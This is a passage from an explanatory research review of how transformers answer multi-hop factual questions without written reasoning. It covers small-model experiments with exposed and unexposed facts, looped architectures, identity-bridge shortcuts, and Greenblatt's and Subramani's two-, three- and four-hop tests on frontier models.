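Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on this data. After about 14,000 training steps, it answered over 99 per cent of the training questions correctly, but its accuracy on new combinations of exposed facts had never exceeded 9.2 per cent. They kept training for about fifty times as long, and accuracy on the new combinations rose to nearly 100 per cent, a late generalisation that researchers call grokking. Accuracy on combinations of two unexposed facts stayed at zero, even after two million steps.

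The model goes on changing after it already answers every training question correctly. Wang and colleagues explain this by comparing how much each solution has to store. Memorising this training set means storing about 314,000 single and combined facts, roughly four times as many as chaining requires, even though chaining stores a second copy of every exposed fact. Training also applies weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights and so favours solutions that need less storage.

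Several of their results fit this explanation. Generalisation came sooner with stronger weight decay and with more combined examples per fact, which give the model more to memorise. With 18 combined examples per exposed fact, the model reached 96.7 per cent on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data. Enlarging the set of facts while keeping this ratio fixed made no difference.

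Wang and colleagues also followed the model's internal states during training. The vector at the first relation in layer 5 already encoded the bridge entity while the model was still memorising, but replacing that vector had little effect on the answer. Its influence on the answer grew as accuracy on new combinations rose. So for a long time the model represented Ben internally but produced its answer through a direct link that didn't use him.

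### Which of the two facts has to be exposed

Wang and colleagues tested unexposed facts only in questions where both facts were unexposed, so they could not tell whether the first or the second fact caused the failure. In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) added the two types of question in which only one fact is unexposed. Their model first memorised its training data and then learned to answer new combinations of exposed facts. Much later, it also learned to answer questions whose first fact was unexposed, but it never learned to answer those whose second fact was unexposed. In the miniature world, it would eventually name the teacher of Eva's boss but never the neighbour of Ana's friend.

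In another experiment, Ye and colleagues removed some of the exposed facts from the second hop of the combined examples. The training data still included these facts on their own and as first hops. The model failed on questions that needed them as second hops, while its accuracy on other questions did not change. So a model can learn a fact and use it as a first hop without being able to use it as a second hop. Facts that appeared more often as second hops in training became usable in that position earlier.

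The one-way flow of information in a transformer explains much of this difference. In a question such as "Eva, boss, teacher", the vector at "boss" can depend only on "Eva" and "boss", so it is the same whether or not another relation follows. Learning the single fact that Eva's boss is Ben therefore trains the same vector that the two-hop question uses. The second hop lacks this advantage because its lookup starts from a different layer. In the single question "Ben, neighbour", the model reads "Ben" at the bottom layer, but in a two-hop question it has to start the second lookup from a vector for Ben in a middle layer.

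The vector must also be in a form that the upper layers can use. Ye and colleagues compared the vectors that the model formed for the same bridge entity when it started from different head entities. During memorisation, these vectors pointed in many directions. Vectors from exposed facts then clustered by bridge entity as accuracy on new combinations of exposed facts rose. Vectors from unexposed facts joined the clusters later, when the model began to answer questions with an unexposed first fact. This last stage occurred when 80 per cent of the facts were exposed, but not when 50 or 30 per cent were.

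Reading a bridge entity with the logit lens was a poor guide to whether the model used it. During memorisation, the lens already gave the right entity for 92 per cent of the bridges that came from exposed facts. Ye and colleagues therefore tested whether the upper layers could use a bridge from a different question. In the miniature world, this would mean inserting the vector for Ben from "Ana, friend, cousin" into a question about the teacher of somebody else's boss. If the model answers "Cleo", it has looked up Ben's teacher, which neither question required. The insertion almost never worked during memorisation. After generalisation it worked mainly in the middle layers, at the first relation. This is good evidence of a reusable operation, because the upper layers could apply the relation from one question to an entity from another.

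The model also learned single facts from combined examples. Ye and colleagues left some single facts out of training but kept them as first hops in combined examples, and the model could still answer the single questions. If the omitted fact were that Gus's brother is Ben, for instance, the model could work it out from the combined examples and name Ben when asked.

Ye and colleagues nevertheless call the success with unexposed first facts "illusory". They argue that the vectors for these facts happen to fall into clusters that the exposed facts had created, so the model never generalised the rule itself. This seems too harsh. If a model has learned that Eva's boss is Ben only as a single fact, and uses it to find Ben's teacher, it has reused a stored fact, regardless of how the vector came to have the right form.

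The same limit appeared on three-hop questions, where the model could use an unexposed fact only if it came first. Ye and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is more than ten times as large, on the two-hop data. It too learned to use unexposed first facts, although its accuracy on those questions fluctuated a lot.

### Two lookups at the same time

Wang and colleagues used a second task, comparing two entities, to show that these transformers can apply at least one learned procedure to unexposed facts. The training data gave each of 1,000 entities a value for each of 20 attributes, such as age, and included some comparisons, such as which of two people is younger. Ten per cent of the facts were unexposed.

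The model again generalised late, but this time it also succeeded on comparisons between unexposed facts. The lower layers looked up each entity's age at that entity's token, and the upper layers compared the two ages. Neither lookup depended on the other's result, so both could use the same copy of the facts in the same layers. The failure on two-hop questions therefore seems to come from having to do the lookups in sequence, which requires the second fact to be available in higher layers.

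### More hops and more data

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 models on questions with two, three and four hops, such as "Who is the instructor of the instructor of Jennifer?" They arranged the entities in five levels, with every fact leading from one level to the next and every question starting at the bottom level. In the larger version of this setup, each of 100 starting entities could begin 400 two-hop questions (20 × 20), 8,000 three-hop questions and 160,000 four-hop questions.

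A model trained on 20,000 two-hop questions, half of all those possible, answered the rest almost perfectly. When trained on the same number of three- or four-hop questions, the model scored below 3 per cent. Yao and colleagues then increased the number of training questions in steps until the model got more than 80 per cent of new questions right. The table shows the smallest number of training questions that achieved this, and their share of all possible questions.

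| World | Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 3 | 50,000 | 20,000 | 40% |
| Smaller | 4 | 500,000 | 80,000 | 16% |
| Larger | 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| Larger | 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

Accuracy could rise abruptly with more training data. In the larger world, training on a million four-hop questions gave an accuracy of 6.3 per cent, and training on two million gave 100 per cent.

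Yao and colleagues conclude that the data requirement grows exponentially with the number of hops. Their results fit this but cover only three chain lengths, and the two-hop figure is an upper bound because they didn't try fewer questions. They trained for 20,000 to 40,000 steps, and longer training might have reduced the data needed, since Wang and colleagues found that generalisation came very late in training.

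To find the cause, Yao and colleagues kept four hops but allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions. The model then needed no more data than for two hops, so the difficulty came from the number of possible sequences of relations, not from having to connect four facts. This result fits poorly with the idea that the model learns one general lookup and repeats it, because such a model should need little extra training for each new sequence. But the models didn't memorise every question either, since with four hops in the larger world they answered all the test questions correctly after training on an eighth of the possible questions.

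The researchers found that in a successful four-hop model, later intermediate entities appeared in higher layers. They also proved a lower bound on the depth this mechanism requires, and the bound grows with the number of hops.

These experiments can't show whether a fact learned in isolation would work as a second hop, because all the test questions combine facts that very probably appeared in training questions too. Questions also always begin at the bottom level, so each fact can occur in only one position in a chain. A model therefore needs only one copy of each fact, in the layers that handle that position, and the problem that Ye and colleagues found would not arise.

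### What the upper layers learn from a single fact

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with all four question types and found the same asymmetry. To explain why learning a single fact doesn't make it available in the upper layers, they started from what those layers have to do. When the model is given "Ben, neighbour", its lower layers retrieve Dan by layer 5, and the upper layers only have to turn the vector for Dan into the output "Dan". The upper layers therefore don't learn from this task that Ben's neighbour is Dan. In a question about the neighbour of Ana's friend, however, they receive a vector for Ben and have to retrieve Dan from it.

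Zhang and colleagues found support for this account by fitting a linear formula that predicted the final layer's vector from layer 5's. For single facts the prediction was almost perfect, as one would expect if the upper layers only convert a finished answer into an output. It was clearly worse for two-hop questions, so the upper layers do more computation on those. However, a poor linear fit doesn't show that the extra computation is a second lookup.

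The second test blocked the flow of information between tokens in three layers at a time. For single facts, blocking the flow from the entity's token to the relation's token reduced accuracy when done in the lower layers but made little difference in layers 6 to 8. For two-hop questions, blocking the flow from the first relation's token to the second relation's token had almost no effect in the lower layers but reduced accuracy to nearly zero in layers 6 to 8. The upper layers therefore need the bridge entity for a two-hop question, but for a single fact they no longer need information about the entity in the question.

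Zhang and colleagues also repeated their patching experiment at different stages of training. Early on, replacing the bridge vector with one for the same entity from a single fact usually made the answer wrong. Replacements from exposed facts began to work when the model learned to answer new combinations of those facts, and replacements from unexposed facts did so when it learned to use unexposed first facts. Putting random noise in the same place lowered accuracy, so the model wasn't ignoring that position.

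These tests show where the second lookup takes place, and a further experiment showed what it lacks. Zhang and colleagues gave only the upper layers of a trained model extra training on the unexposed facts. These layers received internal vectors instead of words, such as the ones for Ben and for "neighbour", and had to produce "Dan". Although the extra training contained no two-hop examples with unexposed facts, accuracy rose substantially on both types of question that the model had failed. The existing circuit could use a fact once it was available in the layers where the second lookup runs.

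Zhang and colleagues describe the problem as upper layers that learn to map instead of to reason. This wording could mislead, because the same layers do look up the second fact when it is exposed, so they lack particular facts rather than the ability to look them up. Wang and colleagues had made a similar argument, that training doesn't push a model to store an unexposed fact in its upper layers. Zhang and colleagues also explain why training on the single fact doesn't do this.

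Their remedy is a looped transformer, in which the upper four layers use the same weights as the lower four, so a fact stored for the first pass is also present in the second. The table shows percentage accuracy by question type. The last column covers questions about real people and the entities connected to them, from the public database Wikidata.

| First fact, second fact | Standard | Looped | Looped, real facts |
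|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed, exposed | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Unexposed, exposed | over 80 | 97 | 98 |
| Exposed, unexposed | about 0 | 97 | 79 |
| Unexposed, unexposed | about 0 | 84 | 66 |

Elsewhere the paper reports lower accuracies for the looped model, 80 per cent when only the first fact was unexposed and 60 per cent when both were. The higher accuracies may come from a deeper version of the model, since adding layers improved the results.

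For the loop to help, the second pass must also receive Ben in a form it can use. In the looped model, the bridge vector entering the second pass was very similar to the vector the model forms early on when it reads the entity's name (a cosine similarity of 0.81, where 1 means the same direction). In the standard model, the similarity was about zero. Researchers can also get facts into the right place by changing the training data. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, closed the gap in a standard transformer by also training it on single facts in the position of the second hop.

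### A hundred thousand invented people

Most of these experiments use worlds made of symbols, but Karmim and colleagues described their invented people in ordinary sentences. They divided the people into two groups of 50,000, and each person's friends and enemies belonged to that person's own group. Only people in the first group appeared in sentences that combined two facts, such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford".

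Without any combined sentences in pretraining, the models correctly answered at least 97 per cent of the single questions and about 1 per cent of the two-hop ones. Fine-tuning on two-hop questions raised accuracy to only 8 per cent for the first group and didn't help the second. Karmim and colleagues then tried nine additions to the pretraining text, some in a structured format instead of sentences. The best mixture gave the 76 per cent accuracy for exposed people, but none of the nine exceeded 2 per cent for unexposed people.

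Some of the additions also lowered the models' accuracy on single facts about the unexposed group, in one case to 37 per cent. But in a repeat of the experiment with an architecture like Llama 3's, accuracy with one mixture was 99 per cent on single-fact questions about unexposed people, 1 per cent on two-hop questions about them, and 77 per cent on two-hop questions about exposed people.

Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations tied to particular people, mainly because the models failed on unexposed people. But a model with a working two-step circuit would also fail on these people. Because the two groups are not connected, every question about an unexposed person combines two unexposed facts. Wang and colleagues' model failed on this type of question, although it had a circuit that could chain exposed facts in new ways.

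Other results in the paper are better evidence that the models relied on associations. With the best mixture, the models named the right friend or enemy 60 per cent of the time, yet they correctly answered 76 per cent of the two-hop questions that depended on a friend or enemy. When they got both sub-questions right, they answered 60 per cent of the two-hop questions correctly. If these figures describe the same questions, accuracy must have been higher than 76 per cent when the models got at least one sub-question wrong. A model that chained the facts should be more accurate when it gets both sub-questions right.

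This evidence also has weaknesses. It may be easier to form a usable representation of a friend than to write out one name among 100,000. Another table in the paper gives a conflicting figure of 99 per cent for single questions about the same group with the same mixture. Still, in every condition that raised two-hop accuracy well above chance, that accuracy was lower when both sub-answers were right than overall.

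These models may have relied on associations because chaining would have saved them relatively little storage. Each person has eight single facts, counting the friend and the enemy, and 16 two-hop facts. A model that memorises everything stores up to 24 items per person, while a model that chains needs up to 16, if it keeps two copies of each single fact. In Wang and colleagues' world, memorising took four times as much storage as chaining. Karmim and colleagues devoted 70 per cent of the training text to combined statements to encourage composition, but repeating the same statements doesn't increase the storage needed to memorise them.

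### A working circuit with a near-total gap

The two conclusions are about different models, so both could be correct. Karmim and colleagues' models may have stored combined answers for the people they had practised on. The models trained on symbols passed tests that would be hard to pass with only a set of associations. Their upper layers used bridge vectors from other questions, as well as new facts once those facts were available in the right layers.

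Such a circuit can coexist with almost any compositionality gap. In Wang and colleagues' world, 95 per cent of randomly chosen chains end in an exposed fact. A standard model like the one Zhang and colleagues trained would have a gap of about 6 per cent on such a sample, but nearly 100 per cent on questions chosen because their second fact is unexposed. If only one fact in twenty had served as a second hop, the model's gap on a random sample would be at least 95 per cent, even though it could chain facts well whenever the second one was available. It would reuse the lookup operation, and often the stored first fact, but not the stored second fact.

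Karmim and colleagues could help distinguish the two explanations by giving some unexposed people a friend in the exposed group and asking for that friend's birthplace. A model with a two-step circuit could succeed, because it would already have used the second fact as a second step, while a model that had stored only associations for particular people would fail, because it had not been trained on two-hop questions about the person in the question. A failure would be harder to interpret than a success, because Ye and colleagues' models learned to use unexposed first facts only late in training, and only when most of the facts were exposed.

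It is uncertain how often ordinary text creates the conditions for such a circuit. Zhang and colleagues put the minimum at about 5.4 combined examples per exposed fact, and they cite a ratio of only about 0.5 for a well-known set of real multi-hop questions. To reach a high enough ratio with Wikidata, they had to select a dense region around 100 well-connected people. Large pretrained models may also store facts differently, since a model that Feng and colleagues fine-tuned could use some new facts as second hops without training examples that used them that way.

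## Changes to data and architecture that close the gap

A small transformer can store the fact that Ben's neighbour is Dan, have a working circuit for two-hop questions, and still fail to name the neighbour of Ana's friend, who is Ben. Each explanation of this failure suggests a change to the data or architecture. If making only that change fixes the failure, the result supports the explanation, unless the model has learned a new shortcut.

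### Single facts in the position of the second hop

Venuto and Venuto kept the architecture and the two-hop examples the same and changed only how the training data presents single facts. The table shows the format they added, with the people from the miniature world as examples.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single fact | Ben | neighbour | | Dan |
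| Two-hop question | Ana | friend | neighbour | Dan |
| Added format | (placeholder) | Ben | neighbour | Dan |

In the two-hop question, the model represents Ben at the second position and looks up his neighbour at the third. The added format puts the words "Ben" and "neighbour" in those positions. The placeholder carries no information, and the format adds no new facts or combinations.

Venuto and Venuto trained an eight-layer transformer on a world of 200 entities with 20 relations each. Of the resulting 4,000 facts, 5 per cent were unexposed. With the ordinary training data, accuracy on questions that combine two unexposed facts stayed near zero. When every fact also appeared in the new format, accuracy eventually reached 100 per cent, again long after the model had memorised its training data.

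The model probably succeeded by chaining the facts rather than by linking the head directly to the answer. Each entity begins 400 two-hop chains (20 × 20), but the world has only 200 entities, so most entities are the answer to some two-hop question about any given head. The model has to use both relations to choose among them, and it never saw these combinations in training. Venuto and Venuto measured only accuracy, however, and did not examine the model's internals.

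They also removed parts of the remedy one at a time:

- When the exposed facts did not appear in the new format, the model failed on unexposed combinations, even though it had seen every unexposed fact in the second-hop position.
- When only some of the unexposed facts appeared in the format, the gap closed only partly.
- When the training data had no two-hop examples, the model failed on all new combinations, including those of exposed facts.

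The new format does not force the model to store a fact in its upper layers. The lower layers could still retrieve Dan by themselves, as Zhang and colleagues found for ordinary single facts. This may explain the first result, which would be surprising if word position were the whole problem.

Venuto and Venuto suggest that the exposed facts connect the new format to the two-hop examples. The upper layers may already have a lookup for exposed facts, which takes a person from the second position and a relation from the third. The same lookup can handle exposed facts in the new format, and weight decay favours using one mechanism for both. Unexposed facts learned in the new format would then be stored where the second hop can use them. If only the 200 unexposed facts appear in the format, the model can learn them separately, and training does not push it to use the two-hop circuit.

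If this is right, the remedy lets the model reuse its lookup operation on more facts, but it does so by giving the model a second copy of each fact. Patching could test this by checking whether the upper layers retrieve Dan when the model reads the new format.

The remedy worked less well in Wang and colleagues' larger world, where accuracy on unexposed combinations rose later and had not reached 100 per cent when training ended. Venuto and Venuto expect that longer training would close the gap, but they lacked the computing power to try it.

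### The identity bridge and its shortcut

Lin, Chen and Xu, in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, closed a gap without two-hop training examples. They first took the vector that a GPT-2-style model forms after reading "Ana, friend", where the answer is "Ben", and substituted it for "Ben" in the question "Ben, cousin". The model could not name Ben's cousin. It had learned both to output "Ben" and to read "Ben", but nothing in its training data required it to represent him the same way in both cases. Balesni and colleagues had suspected a similar mismatch in their fine-tuned models.

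To close the gap, Lin and colleagues added training examples they call identity bridges, in which the input and the correct output are the same entity, such as "Ben". With one relation for each hop, GPT-2 and models built like LLaMA, Qwen3 and Gemma then answered almost all two-hop questions correctly. When only some of the bridge entities had a correct identity example, accuracy closely matched the proportion that did.

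This looks like composition, but the same data also worked for a model that is too simple to take two steps. It adds up the vectors *E* of the words in the question and converts the sum directly into scores for the possible answers:

scores = (*E*₁ + *E*₂ + … ) *W*.

Each word therefore adds the same scores regardless of the other words. The invented numbers in the next table show how such a model can pass the test. Ben is one of several possible bridge entities, and his cousin Finn is one of several possible final answers.

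| Word in the question | Score for Ben | Other bridge entities | Score for Finn | Other final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ben | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| friend | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| cousin | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The model outputs the name with the highest total. "Ana, friend" gives Ben (2 points), and "Ben, cousin" gives Finn (3 points). "Ana, friend, cousin" gives Finn 2.5 points and Ben and each of the other final answers 2, so the model answers the two-hop question correctly. But it would also answer "Finn" if we left out "friend", because Finn's half-point lead comes from "Ana" alone.

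No training example connects Ana with Finn. Ana gets the half point for Finn because training favours solutions in which the table of scores has a small nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values), and such tables tend to repeat a few patterns. With the identity example, Ben's row has a high score for Ben as well as its score for Finn. Ana's row also needs a high score for Ben, and copying Ben's whole row at half strength provides one while adding little to the nuclear norm. The copy also gives Ana a score for Finn. Without the identity example, Ben's row needs no score for Ben, so the two rows have nothing in common and Ana's row doesn't score Finn above the other final answers. Lin and colleagues prove that, when each hop has one relation, the simple model succeeds with the identity examples and fails without them. Both results require a technical assumption, and the success also requires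 a large number of entities.

A model that closes the gap therefore may not be computing the answer in two steps. This shortcut also differs from a memorised answer, because it depends on what the model learned about Ben's cousin. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves a similar result in its own simplified setting, where two-hop answers require identity examples and these examples align the learned representations of the head and the bridge entity. The paper calls the outcome two-hop reasoning, while Lin and colleagues call it a shortcut. "Shortcut" seems the better word for the simple model, because it retrieves Ben's cousin without first retrieving Ben.

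The shortcut works less well when there are more relations. If Ana has a friend, a boss and a teacher, each with a different cousin, a link from Ana leads to three answers and doesn't identify the correct one. When Lin and colleagues increased the number of first relations from one to nine, the transformers' accuracy fell much as the simple model's did. This similarity, along with similar patterns in the scores, is their main evidence that standard transformers use the shortcut too. The evidence is indirect, because a weak two-step circuit might also do worse as the task became more complex.

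GPT-2 kept much more of its accuracy when it started with smaller weights or trained with stronger weight decay. Its internal vectors for "Ana, friend" also moved close to those for "Ben", as expected if it had begun to use Ben as an intermediate result. So the same training data may lead to a shortcut or to something closer to composition, depending on the training settings. In Venuto and Venuto's world, where all 20 relations can occur at either hop, accuracy stayed at zero when the training data included identity examples but no two-hop examples.

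Lin and colleagues suggest that pretraining gives large models an identity bridge, because these models learn to repeat words. But learning to repeat words can't be enough by itself, since the models that Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned could presumably repeat the name "Hay" and still couldn't use it to connect two new facts.

### Running the same layers again

Changing the architecture can deal with the storage problem more directly. A looped transformer doesn't need a second copy of a fact in higher layers, because it runs the same layers repeatedly, with the output of each pass as the input to the next:

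*h*ᵣ₊₁ = *F*(*h*ᵣ).

The function *F*, the whole stack of layers, is the same on every pass. The first pass can find Ben, and the second can look up his neighbour with the weights that answer the simple question, so one stored copy of a fact can serve both hops. The architecture doesn't guarantee this. When Niu edited a single fact in looped models, the change seldom carried over to the two-hop answer.

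*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on Wang and colleagues' larger world without changing the training data. A four-layer model that ran its layers once failed completely on questions combining two unexposed facts, but models that ran the four layers two, four or eight times learned to answer them. With four passes, accuracy levelled off after about 2,000 rounds of training, compared with 7,000 for two passes.

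The most useful comparison is with a standard eight-layer model, which does as much computation as two passes through four layers and has twice as many layers for storing facts. It never learned to combine unexposed facts, so more computation and storage were not enough. This supports the view that the model needs to use the same facts at both steps.

Kohli and colleagues found a second obstacle in the standard model. With unexposed facts, the bridge entity became readable only from about layer seven, which left almost no layers for another lookup. They disrupted the head entity and first relation in the looped model and restored the original vector at one layer at a time. Restoring it at any layer of the first pass helped recover the final answer, so the second pass was using the result of the first.

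### More hops than in training

A looped model can also run for more passes on harder questions. Kohli and colleagues trained models on questions about 200 entities and ten relations, starting with two hops and adding one whenever accuracy reached 95 per cent. A model trained with eight passes learned questions of up to 16 hops. It struggled on longer questions with eight passes, but with more passes it could answer questions of up to 24 hops. Models trained with four passes or fewer did not improve in this way.

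The drop in training needed for each extra hop is further evidence of a general operation. A model that used a varying number of passes in training needed over 1.3 million training steps to learn questions of up to four hops. After that, each additional hop took fewer than about 8,000 steps. If the model had been learning a separate procedure for each length, we would expect longer questions to keep requiring many more steps.

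Too many passes hurt performance, an effect Kohli and colleagues call overthinking. As the number of passes increased, the model's margin for the right answer over its nearest rival rose to a peak and then fell. The peak was lower for questions with more hops. Varying the number of passes during training slowed the decline but did not remove the limit on how many hops the model could handle.

An earlier version of the experiment seemed much more successful, because models trained on questions of up to 40 hops did well even at 80. But when Kohli and colleagues replaced a model's internal vectors for a 60-hop question with vectors from another question, only changes near the end of the list of relations had much effect. The models were using only the last few relations to infer the answer.

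This works because many people can have the same boss, so after the relation "boss" it no longer matters which of them we started from. Each such relation merges more paths, and after enough relations almost every starting point leads to the same person. Kohli and colleagues removed the shortcut by making each relation a permutation, so that no two people share a boss. Their 24-hop result comes from this stricter version. As with the identity bridge, accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

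### A bridge the second pass can read

Looping makes the second fact available, but the model also has to use the bridge entity to find it. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoLoop*, separated these two requirements. They built two worlds of 500 entities each that shared the same 50 relations but no entities. The training data included every individual fact from both worlds but two-hop examples from only one.

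An ordinary looped model with two passes correctly answered 71.1 per cent of new questions about the exposed world but only 8.3 per cent about the unexposed one. The model recalled every individual fact correctly after one pass, so missing facts could not explain the difference. It had also found the bridge entity, since the logit lens assigned the correct bridge a probability of essentially 1 after the first pass in both worlds.

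However, the vector that represented the bridge was not very similar to the embedding that the model uses when it reads the same name as input. The cosine similarity was 0.33 in the exposed world and 0.27 in the unexposed one. The second pass therefore received Ben in an unfamiliar form. Fu and colleagues tested whether this mattered by changing the vector *h* between the passes, without any further training:

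new *h* = (1 − α)*h* + α × embedding of the most probable word.

With α at 0.1, accuracy in the unexposed world rose from 8.3 to 25.9 per cent. With α at about 0.5, it was close to 100 per cent in both worlds. The trained model thus already had the facts and a lookup that could use them, but it lacked a suitable connection between the two passes. This is stronger evidence about the cause than a successful new architecture would be, because the weights stayed the same.

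The intervention resembles writing out an intermediate step, except that the model selects its most probable name and processes it again internally. Success therefore shows that the second lookup works on something close to ordinary input, but not that the model could have used its original vector for Ben.

DiscoLoop builds this connection into the architecture. After each pass except the last, it averages the word embeddings, weighting each by the probability the model gives that word, and adds the result to the existing vector. If the model gives Ben a probability of 1, the result is Ben's embedding. DiscoLoop reached nearly perfect accuracy in both worlds, while a standard model with the same amount of computation stayed below 20 per cent in the exposed world and near zero in the other. When Fu and colleagues wrote the facts as sentences, such as "Finley's teacher is Anya", DiscoLoop still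 scored about 95 per cent on unexposed combinations.

Fu and colleagues also looked for memorised answers by reading the model's output after only one pass. Early in training, this output was correct for all the two-hop training questions, while accuracy on new questions was near zero, so the model had memorised direct answers. Accuracy after one pass then fell sharply as accuracy on new questions rose. The model had evidently stopped relying on memorised answers and begun to use the second pass.

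Kohli and colleagues' looped models succeeded without the added embeddings, perhaps because they had more examples and training. Their data exposed 95 per cent of the facts, with about seven two-hop examples per exposed fact, whereas Fu and colleagues' data exposed half, with two examples each. Kohli and colleagues' two-pass model also trained for more than twice as many rounds. Given enough of both, an ordinary looped model may learn to put the bridge into a form that the next pass can use. The looped model that Zhang and colleagues examined had done so, at least in part.

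### From small worlds to language models

Most of these tests stop at two hops. Kohli and colleagues' long chains used only exposed facts, so they don't show whether a looped model can combine more than two facts that it has learned only in isolation. Fu and colleagues tested this with three hops. DiscoLoop answered about 65 per cent of the questions correctly, while the ordinary looped model stayed near zero. They did not test DiscoLoop on more hops than it had seen in training.

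The artificial data also omits difficulties found in ordinary language. Venuto and Venuto's remedy depends on fixed positions, but in ordinary text the same fact can appear almost anywhere, so position alone is unlikely to explain the gap in large pretrained models. DiscoLoop's symbolic tests give every entity its own token, but a real name may span several, so the embedding of the most probable next token might represent only the beginning of the name.

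To move closer to ordinary language, Fu and colleagues trained three looped models with 440 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of text. DiscoLoop averaged 50.5 per cent on seven standard benchmarks, compared with 49.3 for an ordinary looped model. The difference is small, and none of the benchmarks isolates two-hop recall, so the gain may have little to do with composition. Fu and colleagues propose adding the same kind of loop to larger pretrained models, which would test whether those models already have usable facts and lookups and lack only a connection between them.

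## Frontier models answering multi-hop questions without written reasoning

Outsiders can test how long a chain of facts the largest commercial models can follow when forbidden to write anything before the answer, though they can't add loops to these models or choose their training data. In January 2026 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt published a dataset for this purpose. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 60 per cent on two-hop questions comes from this dataset.

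### Chains that nobody has written down

Greenblatt built most of the questions around whole numbers. One fact supplies a number, such as an element's atomic number or a person's age at death. The next step uses that number to identify something unrelated, such as the twelfth US state to join the union, or the winner of an award in the year 1900 plus the number.

An invented example of the same form is "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of copper?" Copper's atomic number is 29, and Thomas Mann won the 1929 prize, so the question takes two hops and an easy addition. Asking for the day of the month on which that winner was born adds a third hop (Mann was born on 6 June), and asking which US state was that number to join the union adds a fourth (Massachusetts was the sixth).

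There is no reason for a text to connect copper with Thomas Mann, let alone with Massachusetts, so a model is very unlikely to have memorised the link. Yang and colleagues had to search billions of documents to remove such links from natural questions, but Greenblatt's questions are so arbitrary that few such links should exist. Greenblatt also limited guessing by using types of question with many possible answers and intermediate results. For either, always guessing the most common one would be right less than 5 per cent of the time. He also avoided steps that a model could complete just by reading the question. The phrase "the 17th US president" accompanies the name Andrew Johnson so often that it works almost like a second name for him, so a question about that president's birthday is closer to one hop than two.

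Missing facts explain very few of the failures, at least for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which answered 99.7 per cent of the single questions correctly, and 96.8 per cent of the combined ones when it could reason in writing. The table shows accuracy without written reasoning, in per cent. For Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, the headline results include the filler text described below.

| Model | Two hops, question only | Two hops, headline result | Three hops, question only | Three hops, headline result |
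|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | – | 9.7 | – | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |

Opus 4 did better than Opus 4.5, so newer models were not always better. Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions, a sharper fall than we would expect from random errors. The third hop cut Gemini's accuracy from 60 to 34 per cent. If a fourth had reduced accuracy by the same proportion, Gemini would still have answered about 19 per cent of the questions correctly. Running out of layers would produce a more abrupt drop like this one, although the four-hop questions may also have involved harder facts.

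As filler text, Greenblatt placed the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. In the picture of a transformer as a grid, this adds 300 columns but no rows, so the model still can't return to a lower layer for the second fact. The extra columns may let it attempt the same lookups several times in parallel. Repeating the question helped about as much. These gains are mild evidence against memorised answers, because a direct link from copper to Thomas Mann shouldn't need 300 extra tokens.

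Gemini's scores are less certain than the others because Google doesn't let users turn off the model's reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's answer, which usually made it skip the reasoning, and he marked every response that returned any reasoning as wrong. The model could still have reasoned without this being reported by the service he used. He put the chance that this seriously inflated the results at a little under 10 per cent. The failures on four-hop questions support his estimate, since hidden written reasoning should have helped there too. He also limited responses to 20 tokens, and raising the limit made little difference.

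### Adding facts and chaining them

In 2023 the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without chain of thought. He proposed two test questions. One asks for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the mathematician Leonhard Euler's age at death. Opus 4.5 answered it correctly in all 128 of Greenblatt's attempts. The harder question asks for the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Opus 4.5 got this wrong in all 128 attempts, while Gemini 3 Pro got it right 80 per cent of the time with filler and 20 per cent without.

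Larger sets of similar questions gave the same contrast. Opus 4.5 added two recalled numbers correctly 86 per cent of the time, but when asked for the element whose atomic number was the sum, it was correct only 7 per cent of the time. Gemini's accuracy fell from 89 to 36 per cent. Naming an element from its number is easy on its own, so the difficulty is in doing it with a number the model has just computed. The model may compute the sum in too late a layer to do another lookup afterwards. It may also represent the sum in a form that it can use to write the number but not to look up the element.

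When a model adds two facts, it can look both up at the same time, in the same layers. Greenblatt found that models added the answers to several questions more reliably than they chained the same number of hops, though he had expected an even larger difference. On sums of six facts, where the typical total was nearly 300, Gemini came within ten of the correct total 75 per cent of the time. Similarly, the small transformers that Wang and colleagues trained could compare two people's ages from unexposed facts but couldn't chain such facts.

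In another test, Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a table for each hop, such as a list of the physics laureates by year, so that it didn't have to recall any facts. When he repeated the question and the tables in the prompt, it answered two- and three-hop questions perfectly and four-hop questions more than 75 per cent of the time. Opus 4.5 can therefore use the result of one lookup in the next without writing it down, so its failures with recalled facts are unlikely to come from a general inability to chain lookups.

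The more likely obstacle is retrieving the second fact from the weights. A model can read a table in the prompt at many layers, including high ones, but a fact in its weights may be available only in the layers that store it. The test doesn't fully isolate this cause, because matching a table entry only requires finding the same string twice, which is also simpler than recalling a fact.

### Astra and the airport question

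In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Subramani compared it with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 prompts, most of them multi-hop questions, and instructed both models to give the answer in their first token. Subramani ran two of the prompts 50 times and the rest 20 times, or 540 attempts per model, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any attempt. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

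One question had four versions. In the shortest, the model has to work out which inventor gave Belgrade's international airport its name, count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Each longer version replaces a place name with a description of the place.

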